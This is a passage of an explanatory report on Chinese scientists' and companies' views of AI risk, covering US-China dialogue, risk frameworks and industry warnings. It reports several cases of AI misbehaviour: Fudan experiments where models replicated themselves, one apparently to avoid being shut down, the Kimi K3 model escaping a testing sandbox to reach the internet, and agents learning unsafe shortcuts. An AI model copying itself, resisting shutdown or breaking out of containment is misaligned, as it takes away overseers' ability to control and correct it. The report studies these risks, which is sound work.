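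The four agreed that advanced AI could threaten human existence and that countries weren't cooperating enough to address the risk. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept from bringing catastrophic risk, and no practical way to do it. Krueger compared building it to "summoning an alien species" and thought laboratories could do so within five years. Sanders asked Xue whether the world had come together over AI as it had over nuclear war and pandemics. Xue answered that the effort had been "not very effective", Responsible Statecraft reported, and complained elsewhere in the discussion that the many regional and bilateral agreements were fragmented. The panelists wanted scientists from both countries to work together on global safety standards.

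Xue also said that the first thing to change was the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). He has a point, since a government that believes it is in a race will find it harder to slow down. The claim is also convenient for a Chinese government adviser, because American politicians use the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Companies in both countries do behave like competitors. Zeng's version, that people need to prevent AI from becoming an arms race, is easier to defend because it doesn't require denying that competition.

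The agreement on the panel is not very surprising. Sanders invited people who were already worried, Tegmark leads the institute behind the call for a prohibition, and Tegmark and Zeng had both signed the 2023 statement. Nobody on the panel spoke for an AI company or for those who think America must build superintelligence first. Two critics from that side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen, objected to Sanders including scientists from China. Sanders replied, in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists from the two countries could too.

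Trump and Xi met in Beijing two weeks after the panel. Trump said afterwards that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) took this remark as an opening for officials on both sides. Shortly before the summit, Sen. Bernie Sanders had urged the two leaders, in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, to let top scientists share technical information and develop red lines for AI. Zeng and Xue had signed on to five such red lines in Beijing two years earlier.

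## Tests and thresholds: Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory

In March 2024, scientists in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval and assistance. Nine months later, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed that red line. They had told two AI systems to copy themselves, and both did. The following July, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested recent models for this and other dangerous abilities, and reported that none had crossed a red line. The two groups defined the red lines differently, so their results conflict less than they seem.

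### Fudan's copying experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) asked whether an AI system could produce a second system without human help. The second system had to do everything the first one did and keep working after the first had stopped. It also had to start up and respond, so copying the files was not enough.

They used Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion. Both ranked below the best models of the time, but they were popular and open-weight. Open weights mattered because a system built on one of OpenAI's private models can't copy the model, which stays on OpenAI's servers. Any "copy" would stop working as soon as OpenAI switched the original off.

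The team connected each model to a program that let it type commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself, and left it alone. They ran ten trials with each model and reset the computer after each one. Llama succeeded five times and Qwen nine times, and neither ever refused. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, and Llama's five successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. But the 14 successes leave little doubt that these models can replicate themselves.

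In three trials Llama failed to work out how to copy itself. It might, for example, overlook the copy's need for a running language model, or start a dummy program in the model's place. In another failed trial, a system identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down one of them, which was the model it was running on.

The team concluded that existing systems had "already surpassed the self-replicating red line". They warned that if people ignored the danger, AI systems would eventually take over more computers, "form an AI species" and work together against humans. Fourteen successes on computers the researchers controlled are too little evidence for such a large forecast. The forecast resembles the idea of AI as humanity's successor, but exact copies don't vary, so a population of them could spread without evolving unless its members also changed themselves.

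In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues followed with a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They tested 32 models from nine families, again with ten trials each, and 11 models succeeded at least once. (The count is nine of 30 in some passages, probably because the team added two DeepSeek models late.) This time the copy had to run on a separate virtual machine, and the system had to notice and install necessary packages that the team had left off the list of required software. Each system had 40 minutes or two hours, depending on its size.

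Mistral's largest model and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters each succeeded in seven of ten trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a decent personal computer, succeeded in three. More capable models generally did better. The correlation between a model's success rate and its score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, was 0.69, and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded in any trial.

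The most striking claim is that one system copied itself without being asked. The researchers gave a system running on Qwen a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut down the old version because it might replicate itself. They then asked the system to keep running and to preserve its ongoing work during the upgrade. The system copied the old version to another server. The researchers took this as a sign that its goals had diverged from those of its operators. A simpler explanation is that it followed the instruction to keep running in a way they hadn't expected. That would still be unwelcome in a real company, but it is weaker evidence of a wish to survive. Pan and colleagues don't say how often the copying happened.

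### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind found less

According to the Fudan team, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, OpenAI tested o1 and later o3-mini, and both companies found that their models could complete only a few of the steps in self-replication. It seems odd that weaker models then completed all of them, but at least three differences could explain it.

The companies tested separate parts of the job, such as getting access to a computer or installing a small model that another firm had published. The Fudan systems had to do the whole job, but each began in a folder that already contained its own code, its model and the scripts for starting them.

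The software around the model was also different. Fudan's version, which the team published, made the model plan three steps ahead and, at every turn, write down what it understood, what was missing and what it had learned. Pan and colleagues suspect that earlier tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities. They may be right, but they couldn't check because the companies had published too little about their own software.

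Finally, the Fudan team did not test o1, o3-mini or Gemini, since those models can't copy themselves in the required sense. In the abstract of the 2025 study, the team says it followed "the same evaluation protocol" as the companies, which overstates the similarity given all these changes. Someone could find out which difference mattered by running Fudan's software on the companies' tasks, and the companies' software on Fudan's.

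### What a prepared machine leaves out

The main objection to the Fudan studies is that copying itself to a prepared machine is very different from an AI system surviving outside a test. In the 2025 trials, the testers gave each system a password for the second machine and a powerful chip to run on. Nobody was guarding the machine or charging for its use. An AI system that had escaped from its operators would have to buy or steal computing power from people who didn't want to provide it. It would also have to avoid notice and keep this up for weeks or months.

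Llama is an open-weight model that anyone can download, so one more copy of it does little harm in itself. A secret model inside a company would have to get its own parameters past the company's security before it could run anywhere else, and the Fudan experiments don't test that.

The systems may not even have crossed the Beijing red line as written, because it allows copying that people approve and assist. The researchers approved the copying by ordering it, and arguably assisted by providing the machine and the password. Their definition of self-replication requires only that the system copy itself to a device "which it has access to". But the red line was supposed to leave a margin of safety, and the experiments show that small, free models could already do the technical part of copying in 2024, so developers can't rely on their models being unable to do it.

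The models in these studies are now several generations old. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. Copying a system consists largely of such tasks, although these figures don't measure copying directly. The companies' early reassurance relied on their models being poor at long technical jobs, so it has held up less well than Fudan's warning.

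### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree rule

The Fudan studies concern a single ability. In the same month as the first of them, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and three colleagues proposed a rule for AI development as a whole in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They plot capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, and argue that ideally both should improve at the same rate, along the 45-degree diagonal. They think real development has fallen far below that line, and they call the result "crippled AI", which is powerful but fragile.

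Two of Zhou's co-authors, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice three months earlier. The paper places the Beijing red lines in the lower right of the graph, where systems are very capable and not very safe. A yellow line, much like the warning thresholds proposed in Venice, marks the point where basic testing is no longer enough.

Suppose someone has scored two systems out of 100 on each axis:

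| System | Capability | Safety | Safety minus capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, an agent that writes and runs code | 70 | 40 | −30 |
| B, a customer-service chatbot | 40 | 55 | +15 |

System B is above the line, so its developer could add 15 points of capability before safety became the limit. System A is below the line, and its developer should work on safety first. If A gained ten points on both axes, it would still be 30 points below the line. The phrase "at the same rate" is therefore misleading for a developer who has fallen behind, who has to improve safety faster than capability until the system catches up.

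The larger problem is that the two axes have no common unit. If the testers had scored capability out of 50, system A would get 35 for capability and 40 for safety, which would put it above the line without any change to the system.

Real measurements have the same problem. For example, a new model might handle two-hour tasks where its predecessor managed one-hour tasks, and refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests instead of 90. Capability has doubled while refusals have risen by a tenth, so safety seems to lag. But the number of dangerous requests that get through has fallen by 90 per cent, so safety also seems to be well ahead, and the graph can't show which description is right.

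Yang and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They say that developers may stray from the line within a defined range, but someone would have to measure that range too. They also describe five levels of trustworthiness, from lowest to highest: perceiving the world reliably, reasoning, making decisions, acting autonomously and working with others. They placed most language models of 2024 on the first level and an early version of OpenAI's o1 on the second. These levels would give the safety axis a rough scale, but they only rank systems, without showing how far apart they are. Yang and colleagues also assign models to levels largely by the safety methods their makers used.

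Some comparisons are still possible without a unit. If system A is more capable and less safe than system B, it is in a worse position than B however one scores the axes, provided that better systems still get higher scores. One could also measure both axes in money. The IDAIS scientists did something like this in Oxford when they asked developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Spending is easy to count, but it measures effort rather than results, so an expensive safety programme could score well and still fail.

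The rule therefore works best for showing that a laboratory has neglected safety, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a particular model. The red and yellow lines are more useful for that, since testers can check whether a model gives serious help with a biological weapon without comparing the result to anything on the other axis.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

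In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI turned those lines into a procedure, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They published version 2.0 in July 2026. The framework has six stages, in which a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the result, reduces the risks and governs the whole process. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai added a companion for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains how the lines work and where open models need different treatment.

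This framework is easy to confuse with the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is closer to the state. China's internet regulator guided that one (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and two organisations under the regulator published it. Both documents have had a version 2.0. Even Tse and colleagues discuss version 2.0 of the state's framework, but their reference leads to version 3.0.

In the laboratory's framework, a red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting closer to one. Version 2.0 has red lines for five kinds of risk:

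- cyberattacks
- biological threats
- chemical threats
- large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. What happens next depends on whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers or publishes the weights:

| Zone | Model stays on the developer's servers | Developer wants to publish the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
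| Green | Release with standard measures | Full release, with documentation and a way to gather reports of harm |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and authorisation, such as identity checks on users and filters on requests and answers | Release in stages, only to approved users, or through the developer's own servers at first |
| Red | Extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

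If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can't take it back. Only the websites that host it and the people it might harm can still respond.

Testers assign a model to a zone by considering its abilities, where people will use it and who might do harm with it. The companion weighs these factors against society's ability to cope. A model that can find mistakes in dangerous laboratory procedures might belong in the yellow zone if it runs on a company's servers with identity checks and a filter. If its weights were on the internet, anyone could remove its safety training and run it unobserved, so the same ability might put it in the red zone. Society could tolerate somewhat more risk if every company that sells DNA checked its orders for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no formula for combining these factors. That is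 probably unavoidable, but two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and commercial pressure could influence a developer's choice.

This broader definition explains most of the disagreement with Fudan. The Fudan researchers counted the red line as crossed once a system made a working copy of itself. In the framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, so a system that can copy itself when given a machine and a password may only count as an early warning. Fudan's definition helps more with noticing a danger early, but the framework's is better for deciding whether to release a model, because people would soon stop taking a rule seriously if it had already put a dozen small, free models in the red zone.

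For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues want developers to evaluate the most dangerous version that a well-equipped outsider could make from the published weights, which may be far more dangerous than the version they release. This standard is demanding because, in research they cite, methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering such knowledge from the training data lasts longer, because nobody can reactivate what the model never learned, but it doesn't help much if a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

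They also want developers to compare a new model with what people can already get elsewhere. If it adds little, its release adds little risk. This is sensible for a single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so many small increases in risk could add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review the total increase from time to time.

Their example of good practice is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. People from Z.ai co-wrote the document, so this isn't an independent assessment, but the release does show that a Chinese company whose reputation rests partly on open models was willing to delay one for safety reasons. *Common Elements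 of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American AI evaluation group METR, listed twelve developers with published safety policies, none of them Chinese.

The companion leaves loss of control out of its list of extra dangers from open weights because it finds no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The Fudan studies give some reason to doubt this. Pan Xudong's team chose open-weight models because systems built on them can copy themselves completely. A system that keeps itself running on scattered computers is much harder to switch off if no company controls its model. The omission therefore looks premature, though one could reply that people already copy these models by the thousand and that the most capable systems are usually closed. The companion promises to add the subject if new evidence supports it.

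### What the laboratory's tests found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported the first tests, which covered seven areas. Several of these, such as self-replication and deception, are ways people might lose control of AI. Every model was in the green or yellow zone. None crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, and only some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed it for self-replication or deception.

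In February 2026, the laboratory updated five of the seven areas. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 13 models, of which eight were Chinese and five American:

- From China: Kimi K2, Seed-OSS, Doubao Seed 1.8, MiniMax M2.1, GLM-4.7, Hunyuan-A13B, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Max
- From the United States: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3 and Grok 4

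There was no DeepSeek model among them. The tests ended on 31 January, so they say nothing about models released later in 2026.

In one kind of cyberattack test, models had to break into a practice server and find a hidden piece of text. They quickly solved easy and moderately hard puzzles but failed when they had to plan far ahead. They also tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at recovering from errors. In the Fudan tests, by contrast, an older Llama model overcame about 90 per cent of the obstacles it met, most likely because installing software is well documented and produces clear error messages, while a server under attack gives an intruder little feedback. The laboratory also expanded its tests of complete, unaided attacks to 32 practice environments. As a defence, it set an attacking AI against a defending one in repeated rounds, which raised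 the share of weaknesses that the defender repaired.

In the persuasion tests, AI models tried to change the opinions of other AI models. Recent reasoning models were much better at this than earlier ones. The laboratory then trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62.36 per cent without making them less capable. This is encouraging for companies whose agents negotiate with other people's agents, but it doesn't protect people, who can't be trained in the same way.

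The finding on deception is more worrying. When between 1 and 5 per cent of a model's training examples were flawed, the model became dishonest about unrelated subjects as well. Removing flawed examples made models only slightly more honest. A company that lets its models produce their own training data, as Z.ai plans to do, would need to keep the data very clean.

Liu and colleagues also use the term "misevolution" for self-evolution that goes wrong. They studied agents that store memories of past tasks and build their own tools, and found that the agents could learn unsafe shortcuts or reuse tools with security holes. Reminding the agents to be careful gave only superficial protection. The following month, MiniMax announced a model that rewrites its own instructions and tools, so this is a practical concern. But when the laboratory watched OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for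 AI agents, it found no clear sign that reading other agents' posts had made them less safe.

The update also tests copying under harder conditions, with scarce computing resources and repeated threats of termination. This is closer to what the Fudan experiments left out, although the researchers still control the environment.

Concordia AI tracks the same kinds of danger over time with a separate monitoring platform, which gives models a risk index. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest index recorded so far rose in one year by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemical risks. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then improved in at least some areas. A 50 per cent rise in the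 index doesn't mean that a disaster has become 50 per cent more likely.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so changes to the tests may explain part of the increase.

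## Warnings from company researchers and from Beijing in June 2026

Professors and state-backed laboratories have given most of the warnings about AI in China, while the AI companies have mostly kept quiet. DeepSeek says less than almost any of them, so reporters took notice in November 2025 when one of its senior researchers said publicly that he was worried about jobs and pessimistic about AI's effect on society. In June 2026, WIRED reported that researchers at a conference in Beijing were alarmed about an AI race.

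### Chen Deli in Wuzhen

Chen Deli of DeepSeek spoke on 7 November 2025 at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. He shared the stage with the heads of five other young companies, including the robot maker Unitree. People in China call the six firms "little dragons". According to Reuters' *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025), DeepSeek had made only one other public appearance since its breakthrough that January, at a televised meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Xi Jinping.

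Someone asked Chen about DeepSeek's success and how its open-source approach would help AI to progress. His answer covered three periods:

- In the short term, AI could be a great help to people.
- In five to ten years, it could be good enough to take over some of their work, and people could lose their jobs.
- In ten to twenty years, it could take over the rest of their work. Society could then face a "massive challenge", and technology companies would need to act as its "defender".

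He said he was "extremely positive about the technology" but took a negative view of what it could do to society.

The danger in this account is unemployment. Reuters quotes nothing from Chen about machines that escape control or kill people, although the headline about a dark future for humanity could easily give that impression. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, gave the same story a more accurate headline, *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025).

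The reports also differ on how much human work AI would take over. In the Reuters report it is "the rest", while in TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* it is "most human work". The difference may only be a translator's choice, but it makes the Reuters forecast bolder. An AI that did all human work would have to match people at practically everything, including plumbing and nursing, so the Reuters version implies AGI and capable robots by 2045 at the latest, which is roughly Huang Tiejun's date. The TMTPOST version could come true with machines that fall well short of AGI.

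Digitimes describes Chen's answer as a three-stage framework. Chinese discussions of AI often use stages, but Chen's are unusual because they follow what happens to people. Zhang Bo, for example, defines his stages by what the machine interacts with.

Chen's call for companies to act as "defenders" is the least developed part of his warning, because Reuters quotes no measures they would take. A company could tell the public early which jobs its models are about to do, pay to retrain people, or hold back a product, with each step costing more than the last. The same companies would also profit from replacing the workers they were defending. In June 2026, DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department so that it could become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). This is consistent with Chen's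 statement that he was in favour of the technology, but it suggests that his pessimism wasn't slowing the company down.

Job losses and loss of control are connected. Much of people's power over companies and governments comes from being needed, because workers can strike and taxpayers fund the state. If AI did all the work, people could lose that power even if every machine obeyed orders. Chen didn't make this argument in the reported remarks, but it is the best reason for someone who worries about control to take his forecast seriously.

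The setting makes his sincerity somewhat easier to believe. He was speaking to a Chinese audience at an official event, and giving a gloomy answer to a friendly question about his company's success had no obvious benefit for DeepSeek. His answer also shows that in late 2025 a company researcher could speak at a government event and predict mass unemployment.

### DeepSeek on agents, and Kimi K3's escape

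Chen's forecast does not depend on AI systems misbehaving, but a later DeepSeek paper discusses systems that do. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) reports that Liang himself co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy".

The word could describe several different faults. An agent might report that it had tested a program when it hadn't, delete files that its user wanted to keep, or get around a restriction to finish a task. These faults would be measured differently, for example by counting false reports or attempts to exceed permissions, and an agent could do well on one measure and badly on another. Readers therefore can't learn from the adjective alone how often agents fail or how much harm they do. Thorbecke was also writing an opinion column in favour of slowing the race. Her account does at least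 show that the founder of China's most secretive leading AI company was willing to criticise, under his own name, the kind of product that the whole industry is trying to build.

In August 2026, the American cybersecurity research firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, had escaped from a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that blocks outside information, so that testers can see whether a model solves a problem by itself. Kimi K3 found loopholes that let it reach the internet, according to *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026).

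News reports disagree about whose test it was. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, which carries a Reuters story, describes the environment as "developed by" Britain's AI Security Institute, while Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, describes it as "operated by" the institute. The institute publishes some of its testing tools for anyone to use, so Frontier most likely ran the test in an environment that the institute had built. If the institute ran the sandbox, a government laboratory failed to contain a model, but if Frontier ran it, Frontier might have set it up badly.

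The whole account also comes from one firm, which benefits from attention to security problems. Neither Moonshot nor the institute commented immediately, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

By Frontier's own account, Kimi K3 did not try to break into outside websites, which makes the incident milder than some at American companies, where models got into other organisations' systems. But Kimi K3 found its own way out, whereas the systems in the Fudan experiments had a password to the second machine.

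Frontier expected other models with similar access to find the same shortcut. That is a problem with the sandbox, and whoever maintains it can fix it for everyone. Frontier's founder, Yaron Singer, also complained that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails. Fixing that problem in the model would help less, because Moonshot has already published the weights.

### The Beijing conference

WIRED's report, published two months before this incident, drew on interviews at BAAI's annual conference. Huang Tiejun chaired the opening ceremony. The two-day event ended on 13 June 2026 and attracted more than 10,000 people, according to 环球网's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026). Attendees included two Turing Award winners, more than 40 founders and heads of AI companies, and visitors from Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT. The panel on self-evolving AI also took place that month.

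The experts who spoke to WIRED were worried about competition without cooperation, which, in Semafor's summary, carries cybersecurity risks that could be catastrophic for both superpowers. Semafor also quotes an unnamed scientist from MIT: "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment." Feedbagel's automated digest, *Chinese researchers warn of 'Chernobyl moment' in unregulated AI arms race*, quotes an unnamed researcher comparing the race to "driving faster and faster while the road gets narrower and the fog gets thicker". Automated summaries make mistakes, so this wording is less certain than the Chernobyl line.

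The digest's headline attributes the Chernobyl comparison to Chinese researchers, while Semafor attributes it to someone from an American university. If Semafor is right, the phrase most likely to convince a foreign reader that Chinese scientists are frightened didn't come from a scientist working in China.

Cybersecurity is a good example for people who blame the race. Suppose an AI system in one country finds a flaw in software that banks use everywhere. The people running it can report the flaw to the software's maker, which protects everyone, including their rival's banks, or keep it secret and use it for spying or sabotage. Reporting it is an easy choice between friendly countries, but rivals are tempted to keep it secret, which leaves banks on both sides exposed to any criminal whose own AI finds it. The scientists who met in London in April expected criminals to have such tools within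 a year.

Rivalry also discourages delay. A company that tests for three extra months bears all the losses from the delay, but everyone shares the benefit. Governments have a similar reason to be lenient with their own firms.

Companies are also part of the race. The digest mentions "a range of private-sector interests" alongside China and the United States, and Semafor reports the warnings next to news of DeepSeek's expansion and Z.ai's plan to fund AGI research through a share listing. DeepSeek and Z.ai are competing with each other for engineers, users and investors. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would do little about this competition unless both governments also enforced it on their own companies.

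A claim quoted in the digest, that there are "no guardrails or protections for the public", goes too far. China requires companies to register models with the authorities and label AI-generated content, as Minval Politika notes in a Russian-language summary of a New York Times report. These rules are protections, though they may not do much to prevent loss of control.

### A Chernobyl moment

The Chernobyl accident began on 26 April 1986 with a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the reactor's cooling pumps. Operators ran the reactor in an unstable state with several safety systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the design of the control rods made the power surge before it could fall, and the reactor exploded. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators apparently didn't know how dangerous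 it was.

In the Chernobyl comparison, the causes of disaster are hidden defects and organisations that keep bad news to themselves. Nobody attacked the reactor, and it had no goals, so someone can fear a Chernobyl moment in AI without believing in superintelligence or in machines that want power. This may help explain why the comparison appeals to people who disagree about those questions. It also fits Kimi K3's escape reasonably well, since that too was a test in which a barrier failed in a way its builders hadn't expected.

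The Chernobyl accident is a more hopeful example than it sounds, because there was a warning in 1983, three years before the explosion, though it didn't reach the people who needed it. The rest of the world learned of the accident two days after the explosion, when workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation. An AI accident might leave no such trace. If an agent copied itself from a company's servers, only the company might be able to tell, and it would have reasons not to disclose it.

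The remedy is therefore to share information, as countries quickly did after Chernobyl. Within five months they had adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of any nuclear accident that could affect them. In 1989 nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded an association to inspect each other's plants and exchange experience. Thorbecke wants something similar for AI, with direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers can share safety information. The two countries would not have to trust each other much, because an early report of a faulty sandbox is useful even when it comes from a competitor.

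The comparison with Chernobyl doesn't hold for the aftermath. People often use "moment" to mean an event that alerts the public to a danger, and some who want stricter rules half expect that only a disaster will produce them. The MIT scientist argued that stricter AI rules shouldn't have to wait for one. After Chernobyl, the world's other reactors were intact and their operators had time to learn. The three undamaged reactors at the same plant went back into service, and the last of them ran until 2000. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not get a second attempt. People could also draw the wrong lesson from a smaller disaster. After 1986 some countries gave up nuclear power and burned more coal and gas than they would have otherwise, and a government frightened by an AI accident might ban useful systems while secret military work continued.

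### Faster, on a narrower road, in thicker fog

The danger in the driving image has a different cause. The car works and no engineer is hiding a report about its brakes, but the driver is going too fast for the visibility.

There is a simple rule for driving in fog, which is to be able to stop within the distance one can see. A car's stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the speed, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the rate of braking. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 83 metres from 100. Doubling the speed triples the distance. If the driver can see 100 metres ahead, both speeds are safe. If the fog thickens until the driver sees only 50 metres, the slower car is still safe and the faster one isn't, although neither has changed its speed.

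In AI, the distance one can see is roughly how well developers can predict what their next systems will do. The stopping distance is how far development continues between the first sign of trouble and a halt. If testers need four months to work out what a new model can do, and its maker releases a successor every two months, two more models are in use by the time they understand the first. The company is then always driving beyond what it can see. This is worse if the fog is thickening, for instance because models learn to recognise tests and behave better in them. The narrowing road would mean that mistakes become harder to survive as systems grow more powerful.

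In the image of driving in fog, danger may come without warning. The remedies are to slow down or to see further, and research on how models reach their decisions would be a way to see further. Sharing information helps less than in the Chernobyl case, because two drivers in the same fog may both be unaware of the same bend.

The metaphor leaves out the reason for speeding. A driver alone on a foggy road would brake out of self-preservation. In a race, a second driver wants to arrive first, and the fog does extra harm because neither driver can see whether the other has slowed down. Zeng Yi and his co-signatories raised this verification problem in Venice. Competition doesn't fully explain the speeding, though, because a driver who believes the road ahead is clear will speed without any rival. Many engineers in both countries hold something like that belief about AI.

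*Mandate of AI*, a visitor's account of Chinese laboratories, compares China's AI industry to Beijing's streets, which have to go around closed districts that belong to the Party, the embassies and the old imperial parks. It argues that the state needs the industry but also confines it. On this view, company researchers control how fast they work but have little say over the industry's direction, so a warning that reaches only them may not reach anyone who can change it.

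### How many experts are alarmed?

WIRED's interviews are good evidence that some researchers in Beijing were worried and willing to tell an American magazine so, but they can't show how common the worry is. The organisers counted more than 200 leading scholars at the conference, so ten alarmed interviewees would be at most one in twenty of them, and a reporter writing about danger will naturally look for people with something to say about it. 环球网 gives the conference's two main themes as world models and agents. Barchart (2026), which carried the conference announcement, lists AI safety as one topic among several, alongside education and the "token economy".

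*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gave more weight to warnings that scientists made in Chinese to Chinese audiences. Chen's speech meets that standard, but WIRED's interviews, conducted by a foreign reporter at an international event, do not. This doesn't mean the interviewees were insincere. Yao, Zhang Bo and others had been saying similar things in China for years, so the alarm is probably real, at least among senior academics.

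Jie Cai, a Tsinghua researcher who works on human–computer interaction and AI safety, said in the New York Times report, however, that people in the industry often ignore such discussions. He said they still see AI as at a very early stage and concentrate on capabilities and innovation. Another person in the report asked how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer was a threat when the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity at once.

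That is a serious explanation for official calm, and it may be sufficient for a system in one Chinese data centre. It is much weaker for a model whose weights people in 50 countries have already downloaded. Officials would also have to know that something was wrong before they shut a system down, and by then hospitals and factories might depend on it.

Visits to the laboratories don't settle the matter, because hosts and visitors both affect what people learn from them. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that people at each laboratory were doing their best to make a good impression. The Beijing News then presented the trip as proof to foreign experts that China could innovate, and quoted an anonymous source who thought his side had more practical experience than the visiting scholars. What makes a good impression also depends on the visitor. Engineers who want to impress other engineers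 will talk about training methods, but a host may well bring up catastrophe if he knows that the visitor cares about it.

Three American policy researchers went to China around the end of April 2026 specifically to discuss loss of control. They write in *Ahead of Beijing* that they wanted to make "the American case" on the risk and hear how their counterparts saw it (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Their wish to make a case suggests that the people they hoped to reach were less alarmed than WIRED's interviewees. The two accounts can both be accurate, because WIRED was talking to researchers and the three Americans were trying to reach people concerned with policy.

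The size of the worried group matters because Americans use their beliefs about China to decide what to do themselves. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. He adds that for a long time several experts insisted China wasn't "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. The Beijing interviews are evidence against the idea that nobody in China sees a danger. They are much weaker evidence that China would slow down, because the people who talked to WIRED don't set the country's policy, and the companies that might have to stop were hiring.

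## The Chinese response to American calls for a slowdown in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of three rival American AI companies agreed that the industry should moderate its pace. Chinese replies came within days and varied largely by source. State newspapers presented the proposal as a plan to hold China back. The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering but promised to keep AI from getting out of control. Chinese AI companies said almost nothing.

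### What the Americans proposed

An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had appeared in July. The subject became more urgent in early September, when Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that people building advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which set out three steps:

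1. Outside evaluators would work inside the AI companies.
2. The companies would coordinate how fast they advance.
3. Countries would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the general idea, and more than a thousand people from nearly all of Silicon Valley's leading AI companies soon signed a supporting statement. In *AI armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke found the phrase "pace the frontier" hollow because few people seemed to know what it meant. She thought vague calls to slow down were a feeble response from anyone who really expected self-improving AI to end humanity.

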